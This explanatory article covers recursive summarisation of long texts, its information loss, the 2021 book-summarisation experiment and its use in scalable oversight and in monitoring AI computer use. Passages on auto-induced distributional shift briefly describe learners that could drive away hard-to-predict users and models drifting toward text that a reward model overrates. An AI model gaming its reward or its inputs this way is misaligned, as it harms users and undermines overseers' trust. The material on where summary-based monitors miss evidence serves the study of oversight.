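# Recursive summarisation for scalable oversight and training data

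## How recursive summarisation works and what problem it addresses

Recursive summarisation condenses a text that is too long to take in at once. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write on request) summarises the text passage by passage. It then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues in rounds until one short text covers the whole. The best-known application is to novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise whole books this way, mainly as a test case for supervising AI work that people have no time to read.

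A person who has not read a book cannot tell whether a summary of it is right. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, identifies the obstacle as the many hours of reading needed to judge a summary directly. Wu and colleagues found that their readers needed over 12 hours on average to read one book and more than another hour to write a summary. That is over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks into which the method breaks the job.

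The hours matter because this kind of training depends on human feedback. People write summaries for a model to imitate, and they choose between pairs of the model's own summaries. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which learns to score new outputs as a person would, and then use its scores to train the summarising model. This takes a great many judgements. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time spent on 100,000 small judgements would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. Some measures take less human time, such as counting how often the words of a summary relate to the topic. But a model trained on such a measure learns to score well on it, not necessarily to summarise well.

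Scalable oversight usually refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the underlying problem. The first, from 2016, is about making limited human attention go far in training. The second, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), is about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Recursive summarisation helps mainly with the first problem, where people lack time rather than ability. For example, most careful adults could judge a summary of a novel if they had two days to read the book.

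Bowman and colleagues also tested a small version of the time problem by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, with help from an error-prone chat assistant. On this task and a set of exam questions, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The study used only four people per task and 100 questions, and the assistant helped through conversation rather than summaries. The results support little more than the general idea that people short of time can get some benefit from an unreliable helper.

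By 2026, AI companies routinely faced a shortage of time for human review. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. Like a long book, a week of an AI agent's activity or a month of one customer's exchanges with a chatbot takes a person a long time to review.

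A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 with a window of 2,048 tokens, so a book of 120,000 tokens would have filled almost 60 windows. Context windows are now much larger, and splitting a novel that fits in one may make the results worse. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* that GPT-4 Turbo wrote somewhat more accurate character profiles when it read short novels in one pass than when it read them in pieces.

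Developers still split long texts because filling the context window wastes tokens and because answers get worse when the relevant evidence is buried among distractions (*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, 2026). Some models also still have small windows. *CourtPressGER* (2025), which has models write press releases about German court decisions, summarises in stages any ruling too long for a model's window. Human reviewers, meanwhile, can read no more than they could before.

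### Two ways of summarising in pieces

Hierarchical merging is recursive summarisation in the strict sense. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, describe a version that needs no special training, only written instructions to an ordinary language model:

1. Cut the text into passages that fit the context window, ending each at a sentence boundary.
2. Ask the model to summarise each passage.
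3. Put as many neighbouring summaries as will fit into one request, and ask the model to merge them. If the window holds W tokens and the new summary may take up to G, then the instructions, the summaries and any earlier context must together stay below W − G.
4. Treat the merged summaries as the new text and repeat step 3 until one summary remains.

The passages of original text are the leaves. The summary tree is the stored set of all summaries, each linked to the texts it came from. A summary's level is the number of rounds of summarising between it and the original text, so a summary of a leaf is at level 1 and a merger of such summaries is at level 2. Some papers use "height" instead, which is one less than the level, so the summary of a leaf is at height 0.

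A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarise alone because it mentions people and quarrels from earlier in the book. Wu and colleagues therefore put as many earlier summaries in front of each passage as fit in the context window. When the model summarises pages 5 and 6, its input also includes the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. Chang and colleagues do something similar when they merge summaries.

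The more summaries each merger combines, the fewer rounds a text goes through. With N leaves and b summaries per merger, merging takes about log N / log b rounds. *FABLES* (2024), a study of book summaries, merges neighbouring summaries in pairs. For a book with 200 leaves, merging in pairs would take eight rounds, while merging in groups of about ten would take two or three. Smaller mergers are easier, but the extra rounds create more chances to lose a detail.

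Incremental updating keeps one running summary of the book, so there is nothing to merge. The model summarises the first passage, then receives that summary with the second passage and revises the summary to include what is new. It continues this way through the book in order. Chang and colleagues found that models kept adding to the summary and rarely removed anything, so a separate compression instruction was needed. Whenever the summary exceeds its limit, the program pauses and prompts the model to shorten it. Hierarchical merging seldom needs this step, and if a merged summary is too long, the program can have the model generate another.

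The two procedures differ in how many times they rewrite a fact. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the size that *BookAsSumQA* (2025) gives as an example for both, a book of 120,000 tokens has 59 passages. Under incremental updating, a fact from the first passage has to be retained through 58 updates, plus every compression, while a fact from the last passage goes through one update. Under hierarchical merging, every passage goes through roughly the same small number of rounds. The advantage of incremental updating is that the model always has a summary of the story so far, and Chang and colleagues found its summaries more detailed, though usually less coherent.

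Both remain in use. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on summarising long dialogues, includes instructions for each. Its final merging instruction sets a strict length limit but also asks the model to keep "all proper nouns, technical terms, and factual details", and the model cannot do both if the dialogue is long enough.

### One tree in numbers

In the 2021 book experiment, an average book had about 200 leaves of around 600 tokens each. The model merged level 1 summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and higher-level summaries in groups of up to eight. These group sizes result in three summaries at level 3.

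| Texts | Number | Tokens in each | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves (the book itself) | 200 | about 600 | 120,000 |
| Level 1 summaries | 200 | at most 128 | at most 25,600 |
| Level 2 summaries | 20 | at most 192 | at most 3,840 |
| Level 3 summaries | 3 | at most 384 | at most 1,152 |
| Final summary (level 4) | 1 | at most 384 | at most 384 |

Going from 120,000 tokens to 384 shrinks the text by a factor of about 312. Each step shrinks it much less, by factors of roughly 4.7, 6.7, 3.3 and 3 at the limits in the table, but these factors multiply. In practice the compression was often greater, because the longest summaries tended to be much closer to 192 tokens than to 384, which would put the ratio above 600.

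As the table shows, a human judge who checks the final summary against the three summaries below it reads about 1,500 tokens, a little over a thousand words, instead of a whole book. Someone who checks a level 1 summary reads one passage of 600 tokens and perhaps some earlier summaries for context. The whole tree contains 224 summaries, and people can check any sample of them.

Such a judge mainly looks for faithfulness, which is whether everything in the summary has support in the source, and coverage, which is whether the summary contains what matters in the source. Wu and colleagues call faithfulness "accuracy", and they told their judges to lower the coverage score of summaries that included trivial details. A summary can be completely faithful and have no coverage, as an empty one does. A 384-token summary of a novel has to leave out nearly everything, so coverage depends on a view about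 what is important, and readers will differ on that.

Wu and colleagues asked people to compare each summary only with the text the model had received, which above level 1 means other summaries. A final summary can therefore be faithful to the three texts beneath it in the tree but wrong about the book. They would have preferred to let judges consult the book where the summaries were confusing, but didn't because the models had short context windows and the judges would have had more work.

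### What to keep afterwards

Many applications keep only the final summary, which is short and convenient, but a reader who doubts a sentence in it can check it only against the full text.

Keeping the whole summary tree takes little extra storage. In the example, all the summaries together come to at most 31,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length of the book. Wu and colleagues point out that a person with the tree can trace a fairly isolated fact back to the original text. A reader would look for the fact in the three level 3 summaries, then in the seven or so summaries under the right one, then in about ten more, and finally in one passage of the book. They would read about 4,400 tokens instead of 120,000. The search works less well for a statement about a theme, which may not come from any single passage. It also can't find omissions, because it starts from something in the final summary.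 To find an omission, a person has to read across a lower level, which at level 1 means up to 25,600 tokens.

A stored tree can also serve as an index. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) cuts texts into leaves of about 100 tokens and groups them by meaning rather than position, so passages from distant chapters can share a summary. A passage may belong to several groups, so the structure is only loosely a tree. To answer a question, the system can search from the top down or compare the question with all the leaves and summaries at once. The second method worked better in a trial on 20 documents. Sarthi and colleagues think this is probably because it can pick the right level of detail for each question, such as a high-level summary for a broad question or a leaf for a narrow one.

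A structured record is a set of labelled fields that a model extracts from a document and the developer stores with it. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, made such records for about 6,000 public-domain books. They divide each chapter into scenes and record each scene's name, the span of text it occupies, the character through whom the reader mainly experiences it and the narrative perspective. They also score each scene from 0 to 100 for action, dialogue, world building, exposition, romantic content, erotic content and pacing. The scores are meant to capture qualities like pacing, which a prose summary tends to lose because they run through a whole scene and are not events. With a field for pacing, the model has to record a value. The text span is as important as the scores because it lets a person or a program return to the exact words.

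Records can be used with both summarising procedures. Yuan and colleagues ran each procedure while requiring the model to fill in four sections about a character: attributes, relationships, events and personality. These sections determine what the model has to look for in each round, so they partly decide in advance what the summary covers. Information that fits none of them is more likely to be left out.

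Wu and colleagues used the tree of summaries as a source of training signal, with people judging the higher summaries against the lower ones instead of the book. Zierstek and colleagues used the summaries to make training data. They kept the human-written book, placed the summaries and records before it as a plan, and trained a model to go from a short request through the plan to the full text.

The remaining use is monitoring. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a system at Anthropic that condenses each interaction with the company's model Claude, some of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. It then summarises many of these summaries together, typically all from one user. One request to click a button on a website looks harmless, but a click farm that defrauds advertisers becomes visible only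 across many such requests. The resulting report cites representative interactions. If the report looks worrying, a human reviewer reads these and a random sample of others, which can reveal things the summaries left out.

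## Theory: why information is lost and when summaries can still support supervision

In the book experiment, Wu and colleagues applied an idea from two papers published in 2018, that answers to small tasks can help a person judge a larger one. Both papers state the conditions a task must meet for this kind of supervision to work, and summarising a long text meets them only partly.

### Judging a large task through its parts

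*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers, and the process repeats. At first the model answers at random, so the person gets only the easy questions right. The model learns to answer those, and its copies can then help the person answer harder ones.

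Their main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A person's quick judgement may be poor, and it takes ten years to see how a design works out. But a person can split the question into separate ones about usefulness, cost and risk, and split each of those again. The division doesn't need to be efficient. Even if ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their combined answer.

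The person may never see all of a long document. If asked about the largest risks in a hundred-page design, they would look at small parts as needed and delegate questions about smaller and smaller parts. Christiano and colleagues hoped this would end in questions that each depend on an isolated fact.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people train a series of agents and use each one to help them judge the next. For example, someone training an agent to write fantasy novels would otherwise have to read every draft. An assistant could summarise the plot, describe how the characters develop and check the spelling. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistant on them with ordinary reward modelling. The book experiment fits this scheme if the lower-level summaries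 count as help for the person who judges the higher-level ones.

Both proposals depend on assumptions about the task. Christiano and colleagues assume that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Leike and colleagues assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Their proposal also requires the division into aspects to be exhaustive, because an agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. They suggest having one agent propose the list of aspects and another look for gaps in it.

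Wu and colleagues acknowledge that recursive summarisation makes a stronger assumption, that the parts can be done independently. In iterated amplification, a person who learns from chapter 30 that a letter was forged can go back and ask a new question about chapter 2. A summary tree only summarises each passage once, before anyone knows which details will matter.

The early evidence for supervision by parts came from Christiano and colleagues, who tested it on five very simple problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. They used a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They say these experiments do not show whether people can divide real tasks. Accuracy fell slightly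 with each added layer of subquestions, because one answer needs several subanswers to be right. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow from one agent to the next or whether training could dampen them.

There is also a little formal theory. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that people can judge only outputs below a certain size. If people give scores, feedback on the small pieces is enough for the learner. If people only choose the better of two outputs, the learner needs feedback at both the low and the high level. Wu and colleagues relied heavily on comparisons and collected them at all levels of the tree, which fits the second result. But the theorems concern agents that pursue goals and subgoals, and nobody has shown that a book can be divided as neatly.

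### What a summary of a summary can contain

Suppose a model writes the level 1 summaries S₁ from a source X, and then writes the level 2 summaries S₂ from S₁ alone. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁)

The mutual information I(X; S) between a source X and a summary S measures, in bits, how much the summary reduces a reader's uncertainty about the source. If a summary S₂ depends on X only through an earlier summary S₁, it cannot carry more information about X than S₁ does. This condition still holds when the model is also given earlier summaries from the same level, as long as S₁ and S₂ each stand for a whole level of the tree.

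Suppose a murder mystery has eight equally likely suspects, four of them women, so a reader starts with three bits of uncertainty about the killer. If the level 1 summary gives only the killer's sex, it provides one bit. If the level 2 summary mentions only "a guest", it provides none, and a model working from that sentence at level 3 cannot recover the answer. The model may write that the colonel did it, but this guess has a one in eight chance of being right. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains the loss as a convergence of messages, in which different stories lead to the same summary and no reader of the summary can tell them apart.

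The same holds for incremental updating. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *ConCise* that each later update can only preserve or reduce the information about the facts in a passage, provided that later passages do not repeat those facts. Novels repeat a great deal, so a running summary can drop a character's profession in chapter 3 and pick it up again in chapter 9. Yan and colleagues avoid losing information through updates by adding a short conclusion after each round and never rewriting the earlier ones. Whatever a conclusion leaves out is still lost, but whatever it includes is kept, so the notes keep growing. In their tests, which stopped at four rounds, the notes used about 65% fewer tokens than carrying the full history. For a book of 200 passages, such notes would be about as long as all the level 1 summaries together.

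Summarisers sometimes appear to break the inequality. Wu and colleagues gave their model a version of *Harry Potter* in which they had renamed many characters, including Voldemort. The model still turned "you-know-who" into "Voldemort", a name it could only have known from training. The theorem holds once this knowledge counts as an input. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the limit in this form, with background information alongside the data. If K is what the model knows from training, then

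I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; (S₁, K))

For a famous novel, K may contain most of the plot, so the limit hardly constrains the model. But this knowledge is of little use to an overseer. In the *Harry Potter* test, it made the summary wrong about the text the model actually had. For last week's record of an AI agent's work, training can supply only what such records usually contain. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue that a summariser trained only to make later answers predictable may fill gaps with plausible text that nothing in its input supports, so they also reward it for keeping each summary closely tied to its source material.

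The inequality shows that summarising cannot add information, but not how much it loses. A summary may omit most of the text and still lose nothing relevant to the question that matters. Jeong and colleagues measure the loss as the information about a target (such as an answer or a user's intention) that the full history has and the summary lacks. They prove that a decision-maker who relies on the summary does worse than one with the full history by at most a constant times the square root of the largest such loss. The constant is very large for long tasks, so in practice the guarantee is useful only when the loss is close to zero.

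A length limit also sets a minimum on how much information is lost. A summary of 384 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 6,000 bits, and ordinary prose carries far fewer. That is very little for a whole novel, but plenty for answering one yes-or-no question about it. Summaries are therefore much safer when the overseer knows the question beforehand. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a question to the summarisation request at every step of the tree. In a sample of 100 questions, they judged that 29 could be answered correctly from the resulting final texts, compared with 10 from the ordinary final summaries. They had to run the whole tree again for each question.

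### How many details survive

In the simplest model of loss, each detail survives each round with probability 0.8, independently of the other rounds. The book tree has four rounds, so a detail reaches the final summary with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. To raise that to 90%, the survival probability per round would have to be about 97.4%.

The more details a judgement depends on, the more likely a summary is to omit one of them. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *H-Mem+*, a paper on memory for long conversations, note that if a question needs c separate facts and each independently reaches the reader with probability p, all of them do so with probability p^c. If three facts each have a 41% chance of reaching the reader, all three will do so about 7% of the time.

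In real texts, some details are more likely to survive than others. A hero's death will probably survive every round, while the colour of a coat disappears in the first. The table compares three cases in which the first round keeps 80% of details on average.

| Chance of surviving each round | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every detail | 80% | 64% | 41% |
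| 1.0 for half of them, 0.6 for the other half | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 1.0 for four fifths, 0 for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only experiments with repeated summaries can show which of these cases is closest to the truth, because measuring the first round alone would not distinguish them. None of the rows can apply to all the details in a book. The final summary in the 2021 experiment was at least 312 times shorter than the book, so if details took the same number of words at every level, only about 0.3% could survive. A rate of 80% per round is possible only for a small set of details that the model is for some reason more likely to keep.

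Whether a detail belongs to that set depends on how important it looks beside the other text in the same request. A stopped watch in chapter 2 is weighed against the rest of chapter 2, and the confession that explains it may be 30 chapters away. Repetition makes a fact more likely to survive. If a book mentions it in five distant passages and each mention has an independent 41% chance of surviving, at least one will survive 93% of the time. But repetition helps only if each mention looks worth keeping.

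### Themes spread over many small details

Wu and colleagues describe how recursive summarisation can lose a theme that is prominent in a book as a whole. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details in many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

Suppose that 40 of a book's 200 passages each contain one slight by a brother against his sister, and that each slight has a 2% chance of being included in its passage's summary. There is then a 45% chance that the first round of summaries includes none of them. On average it includes fewer than one, and a slight that is included will look as trivial at level 2 as it did in its own passage. A person who read all 40 passages in order would notice the resentment long before the end.

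This is a serious problem for supervision because no single step has gone wrong. Each level 1 summary is faithful and covers what matters in its passage. Under the 2021 experiment's instructions, a summary that included the slight might even have lost marks for triviality. A judge could check all 224 summaries against their inputs and approve every one, and the final summary would still leave out what the book is largely about. More training on the same judgements wouldn't help, and might teach the model to drop such details more reliably. In Leike and colleagues' terms, the division was not exhaustive, because none of the tasks included assessing the theme.

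Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to divide the task might do better than a fixed procedure, but doubted it would solve this problem. Asking how the brother treats his sister in each passage would solve it, since each slight would then be a relevant answer, but someone would have to suspect the resentment before they knew to ask. Structured records have the same limit, because someone has to choose their fields in advance.

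### Two attempts to put numbers on the loss

Rate-distortion theory studies the trade-off between the length of a compressed message (the rate) and what the compression loses (the distortion). *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) applies it to summaries. GPT-5.2 breaks a text into short assertions, arranges them from general to detailed, and writes multiple-choice questions for each assertion that the assertion answers. The rate is the number of words in a summary, and the distortion is the number of questions that a reader cannot answer from the summary.

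The framework also gives an ideal curve for comparison. If four assertions take 6, 9, 12 and 20 words, the shortest summary that answers two questions states the two shortest assertions, in 15 words. This ideal is only approximate, since a good writer may fit two assertions into one sentence and use fewer words.

Gong and colleagues had several models summarise passages of about 5,000 tokens at increasing lengths, then had GPT-4.1-mini answer questions about the passages from the summaries. Larger models generally lost less information at a given summary length. Small models did about as well as larger ones below 300 words but gained little from extra length beyond 500. Some longer summaries led to fewer correct answers than shorter ones. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or invented statements in the longer summaries may have led GPT-4.1-mini to wrong answers.

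So a longer summary is not always more informative, and it is useful to test general and detailed questions separately. But the models wrote these summaries directly from the passages, so the curves do not measure how much information is lost over repeated rounds of summarisation. "Hierarchical" describes how the questions are arranged. A model wrote those questions after condensing segments of at most 200 words and merging the results, so the test could miss a theme spread thinly over the whole passage for the same reason that a summary does.

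The retention bound in *H-Mem+* is a theorem, and it covers less than its name suggests. Zeng and colleagues imagine picking one stored item at random and revealing only which unit above it in the tree it belongs to. They ask how much this tells someone about which item it was. If the bottom of the tree has N equally likely items and a higher level has n units, the share of the information that remains is at most

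log n / log N

Applied to the book tree of 200 leaves, the formula allows 100% at level 1 (200 summaries), 57% at level 2 (20 summaries), 21% at level 3 (three summaries) and 0% at the final summary. The theorem is about the ability to locate a passage, and it shows that an index with few entries at the top narrows a search very little there. Zeng and colleagues say explicitly that it does not bound the meaning that summaries keep. The final summary may therefore describe the plot quite well despite its 0%, and the step from leaves to level 1 removes almost four fifths of the text although level 1 is at 100%.

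### What changes when the overseer can consult the source

The data processing inequality limits an overseer who has only the summary S. An overseer who also has the source X has all the information in it, since I(X; (X, S)) = H(X). The summary then mainly helps the overseer find the right place in the source. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) places summaries on a spectrum of self-sufficiency, according to how well each can stand in for the material beneath it. A summary's place on this spectrum limits which ways of searching the tree can work. A summary that doesn't contain the answer to a question must at least lead the reader to the text that does.

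A reader can miss relevant evidence even when the source is available. Zeng and colleagues divide missing evidence into what the search never found and what it found but left out for lack of space. If an answer needs four passages, and the search misses one and the length limit excludes another, the reader gets only two. Their system searches the summaries and the original conversation separately, then passes original text to the model that answers. On 180 questions, switching off the direct search of the original lowered the score for factual answers from 54.8 to 49.9 out of 100, a drop of 4.9 points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 8.6). The model still read original text, but only passages found through the summaries, so the drop estimates the effect of evidence that a search through summaries alone misses.

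Giving the model whole conversations also worked less well than giving it selected passages, with scores of 38 and 60 on the full benchmark of 1,540 factual questions. The two systems differed in other settings too, so selection may not explain the entire gap.

Time limits how much of the source human overseers can check. If the judges in the 2021 experiment had consulted the book, their score for the final summary could have reflected how well it summarised the book, but they would have had to do some of the reading that the summaries were meant to save them. Wu and colleagues estimate that reading one leaf takes about two and a half minutes, so a judge could read ten randomly chosen leaves in 25 minutes. If a crucial event appears in only one of 200 leaves and no summary mentions it, those ten leaves have a 5% chance of including it. For a 90% chance, the judge would have to read 180 leaves,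 which would take seven and a half hours.

Random sampling finds signs of the brother's resentment more easily, but the judge would find it harder to recognise. Ten random leaves would include two of the 40 slights on average, and at least one about 90% of the time. But two slights in ten passages look minor, and the judge would have to read many more of them together to see a pattern.

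## The 2021 experiment that trained a model to summarise whole books

Before 2021, researchers had tried supervision by parts only on toy problems, or on questions they split just once. Wu and colleagues tried it on novels, using several rounds of summarising and paying readers to judge the results. They chose fiction because they expected it to be the hardest kind of book to summarise. A single sentence of a novel usually describes a small event, so a program can't build a good summary by picking out key sentences. OpenAI called the project the first large-scale empirical work on "scaling alignment techniques", meaning methods that keep AI systems in line with human intentions as the systems become more capable.

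### The training loop

The experiment started from two versions of GPT-3, with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The training books came from GPT-3's own training data and averaged over 100,000 words. The people who gave feedback, called labellers, earned an hourly wage, and a second labeller often reviewed their work. Training repeated four steps:

1. Cut a book into passages and run the best model so far up the tree, so that every task has an input. People could have written these lower summaries, but at far too high a cost.
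2. Pick one task from the tree.
3. Show the input to a labeller, who either writes a summary (a demonstration) or chooses between two summaries by the model in training (a comparison).
4. Train the model on these demonstrations or comparisons, then start again with the improved model.

The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, while the comparisons train the reward model r. The difference between the scores that r gives to two summaries of an input x, y₁ and y₂, predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer the first:

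log [P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₂ preferred)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the summarising model π towards summaries with high scores. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model as it was before this stage, so the quantity to maximise is on average

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

In most runs β was 0.02. The penalty limited drift towards odd text that the reward model scored highly, but didn't prevent it completely. Wu and colleagues considered starting each round of reinforcement learning from the model produced by the previous round, but found that the model lost variety. At one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character who "reflects". They therefore started each round from the latest model trained by imitation.

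One model did all the tasks in the tree. An early version of the project used separate models for the two lowest levels, but a shared one worked better. Labellers judged each summary relative to its length, so they rated a 100-token summary on how well it used 100 tokens. Otherwise, they might have preferred longer summaries, and the model would have learned to write up to the length limit.

The reward for one summary also had no effect on the reward for any other. The model got no extra reward for mentioning a stopped watch from chapter 2 in a leaf summary, even if the watch was used to solve the murder in chapter 30.

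### Why training began at the leaves

The model was given summaries of earlier passages as context, but its small window also had to hold the current passage and the new summary. That left room for about ten full-length earlier summaries. Halfway through an average book, after 100 passages, the context therefore included summaries of only the most recent ones. Wu and colleagues also tried giving the model the earlier text itself, but this worked less well because so little of it fitted.

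During training, an older model wrote the model's inputs above the bottom level and the earlier summaries at every level. Training changed the summaries the model wrote, so its inputs in use no longer resembled those it had trained on. This is an example of auto-induced distributional shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term for changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. One of its examples is a news recommendation system, which can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

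Krueger and colleagues worried about learners that exploit the second route. In their simplest tests, ordinary training did not produce such learners, but training that repeatedly copied the best performers in a group sometimes did. The book model had little incentive to exploit this route, because making the next task easier did not increase a summary's reward. The problem was simply a mismatch between training and use, which is worse late in a book and especially high in the tree, where a task depends on more of the model's own output. Wu and colleagues did not measure the effect systematically, but they generally found that more training on the leaves led to better-rated summaries one level up.

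The researchers therefore started at the bottom of the tree, using only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, whose summaries feed the first merger. When those summaries looked reasonable, they added the merger itself, and later the whole tree. This order saved human time, since feedback on a merger is of little use if the summaries going into it are nonsense. They had no fixed rule for when to move on. By the end of the second stage, the model could already summarise whole books, although this training had covered only the first 5% or 6% of each one.

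### What the feedback cost

A labeller took over 50 times as long to read and summarise a whole book as to complete one task from the tree. Writing a summary for the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, including reading. Bottom-level summaries were faster, taking about two and a half minutes to read the text and four to write the summary.

After reading a passage, a labeller took a minute and a half to choose between two summaries of it. Labellers could compare three summaries in pairs after a single reading, which reduced the estimated time per comparison to 2.3 minutes. In practice, a comparison took 1.8 minutes and a demonstration took 6.5.

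But a comparison also provides much less information, at most one bit, while a written summary may contain thousands. To find out whether demonstrations or comparisons were the better use of time, Wu and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller model on leaf tasks. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitation with 20,000 demonstrations. At the measured speeds, the second 10,000 demonstrations would take about 1,080 hours, and the 10,000 comparisons about 300.

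Comparisons were therefore a better use of labellers' time once the model had learned the basics by imitation. The researchers did not repeat this test at higher levels of the tree, where the inputs are worse and labellers agree less.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

For the main test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-rating site Goodreads. These were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote summaries of it, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Unlike the labellers during training, they could compare a summary with the book. The two labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries was better.

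Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. OpenAI says the average human-written summary got a score similar to 6. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is about six summaries. On average, the model's summaries were far worse than the human ones.

Reinforcement learning made a large difference for the 175-billion-parameter model and a smaller one for the 6-billion-parameter model. *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, is an extreme example. The imitation-trained model repeated one sentence about the wreckage and scored 1. One summary from the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 6. It gives a coherent account of the boy's recovery, his sudden wealth and his return to the crash site, but leaves out the chapters set on the plane. It also says that a man named Mark sends him a letter about a bequest, whereas in the human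 summary Mark was a passenger on the plane and Mark's brother passes on the money.

A summary of *In an Instant* scored 2. The novel's narrator dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. The model wrote that the crash killed her friend Mo instead, and then described Mo at a wedding.

The labellers ranked confusion between characters as the most serious problem. The model attributed actions to the wrong person, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the book's author. Wu and colleagues think that joining summaries probably made this worse. The next most serious problem was that the model often missed the point of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president. Summaries also tended to list events without connecting them, focus on the early parts of a book and mishandle flashbacks.

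The ratings may understate how well the method works on other kinds of text. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. The larger version of the model also beat earlier systems on BookSum, an existing collection of books with reference summaries, by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. But some of those books may have been in GPT-3's training data, so the 2020 books are a better test.

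Another result suggests that chance partly determines what a summary includes. The program could cut a book's text in slightly different places each time it summarised the book, and this alone changed the final summaries considerably.

### How much was lost on the way up

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries from any single step of the process. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since the whole-book score reflects the errors of every step. The standards also differed, with each step judged against the text it condensed and the final summary judged against the book. A summary that combines three bad ones can get a good score for condensing them well, but a reader who knows the book will mark it down.

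They also tested whether a model could answer questions about a book from its summaries, using NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. A separate question-answering model read either the final summary or all the summaries one level below it. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that looks for words in the same order as in the correct answers. Answers from the lower-level summaries scored 21.03 and answers from the final summary scored 18.47, so the last merger alone lowered the score by about 12%.

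That probably understates the loss of detail. NarrativeQA's questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries, so the answers are mostly facts that someone had already chosen to include in a summary. The scores also depend on the model that answers. Smaller question-answering models did much worse with the same summaries. An earlier system that searched the full text scored 32.0, and OpenAI amended its original claim about these results after learning of that work.

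GPT-3 answered the questions extremely well without seeing any summaries, presumably because it had memorised a lot about the books. A high score on this kind of test can therefore reflect the model's memory rather than information in the summary. Wu and colleagues reported their main results with a different question-answering model, and checked how well it did with no text to read.

The largest difference came from telling the model in advance what to look for. When the question was added at every step of the tree, 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final texts, compared with 10 without it. The counts rise to 37 and 22 if they include questions that were partly answerable or whose answers a reader could infer. The sample was small, and the researchers judged the results themselves. A substantial share of the dataset also seemed to pair questions with the wrong book,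 so no method could have reached 100. But the model and its window were the same in both cases, which suggests that the model could have kept many of the missing facts and dropped them because nothing marked them as important.

### Errors that labellers could not see

During training, labellers judged each summary only against its direct input, so they could not tell an error in a lower-level summary from a fact.

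The clearest example comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who saw only that passage could easily have made the same mistake.

The merger above it would make things worse, because a proposal matters much more than a dance in a novel about marriage. A merged summary that repeated the proposal would be faithful to its input, and one that left it out might lose marks for coverage. The rules meant to preserve important facts would therefore favour keeping the mistake.

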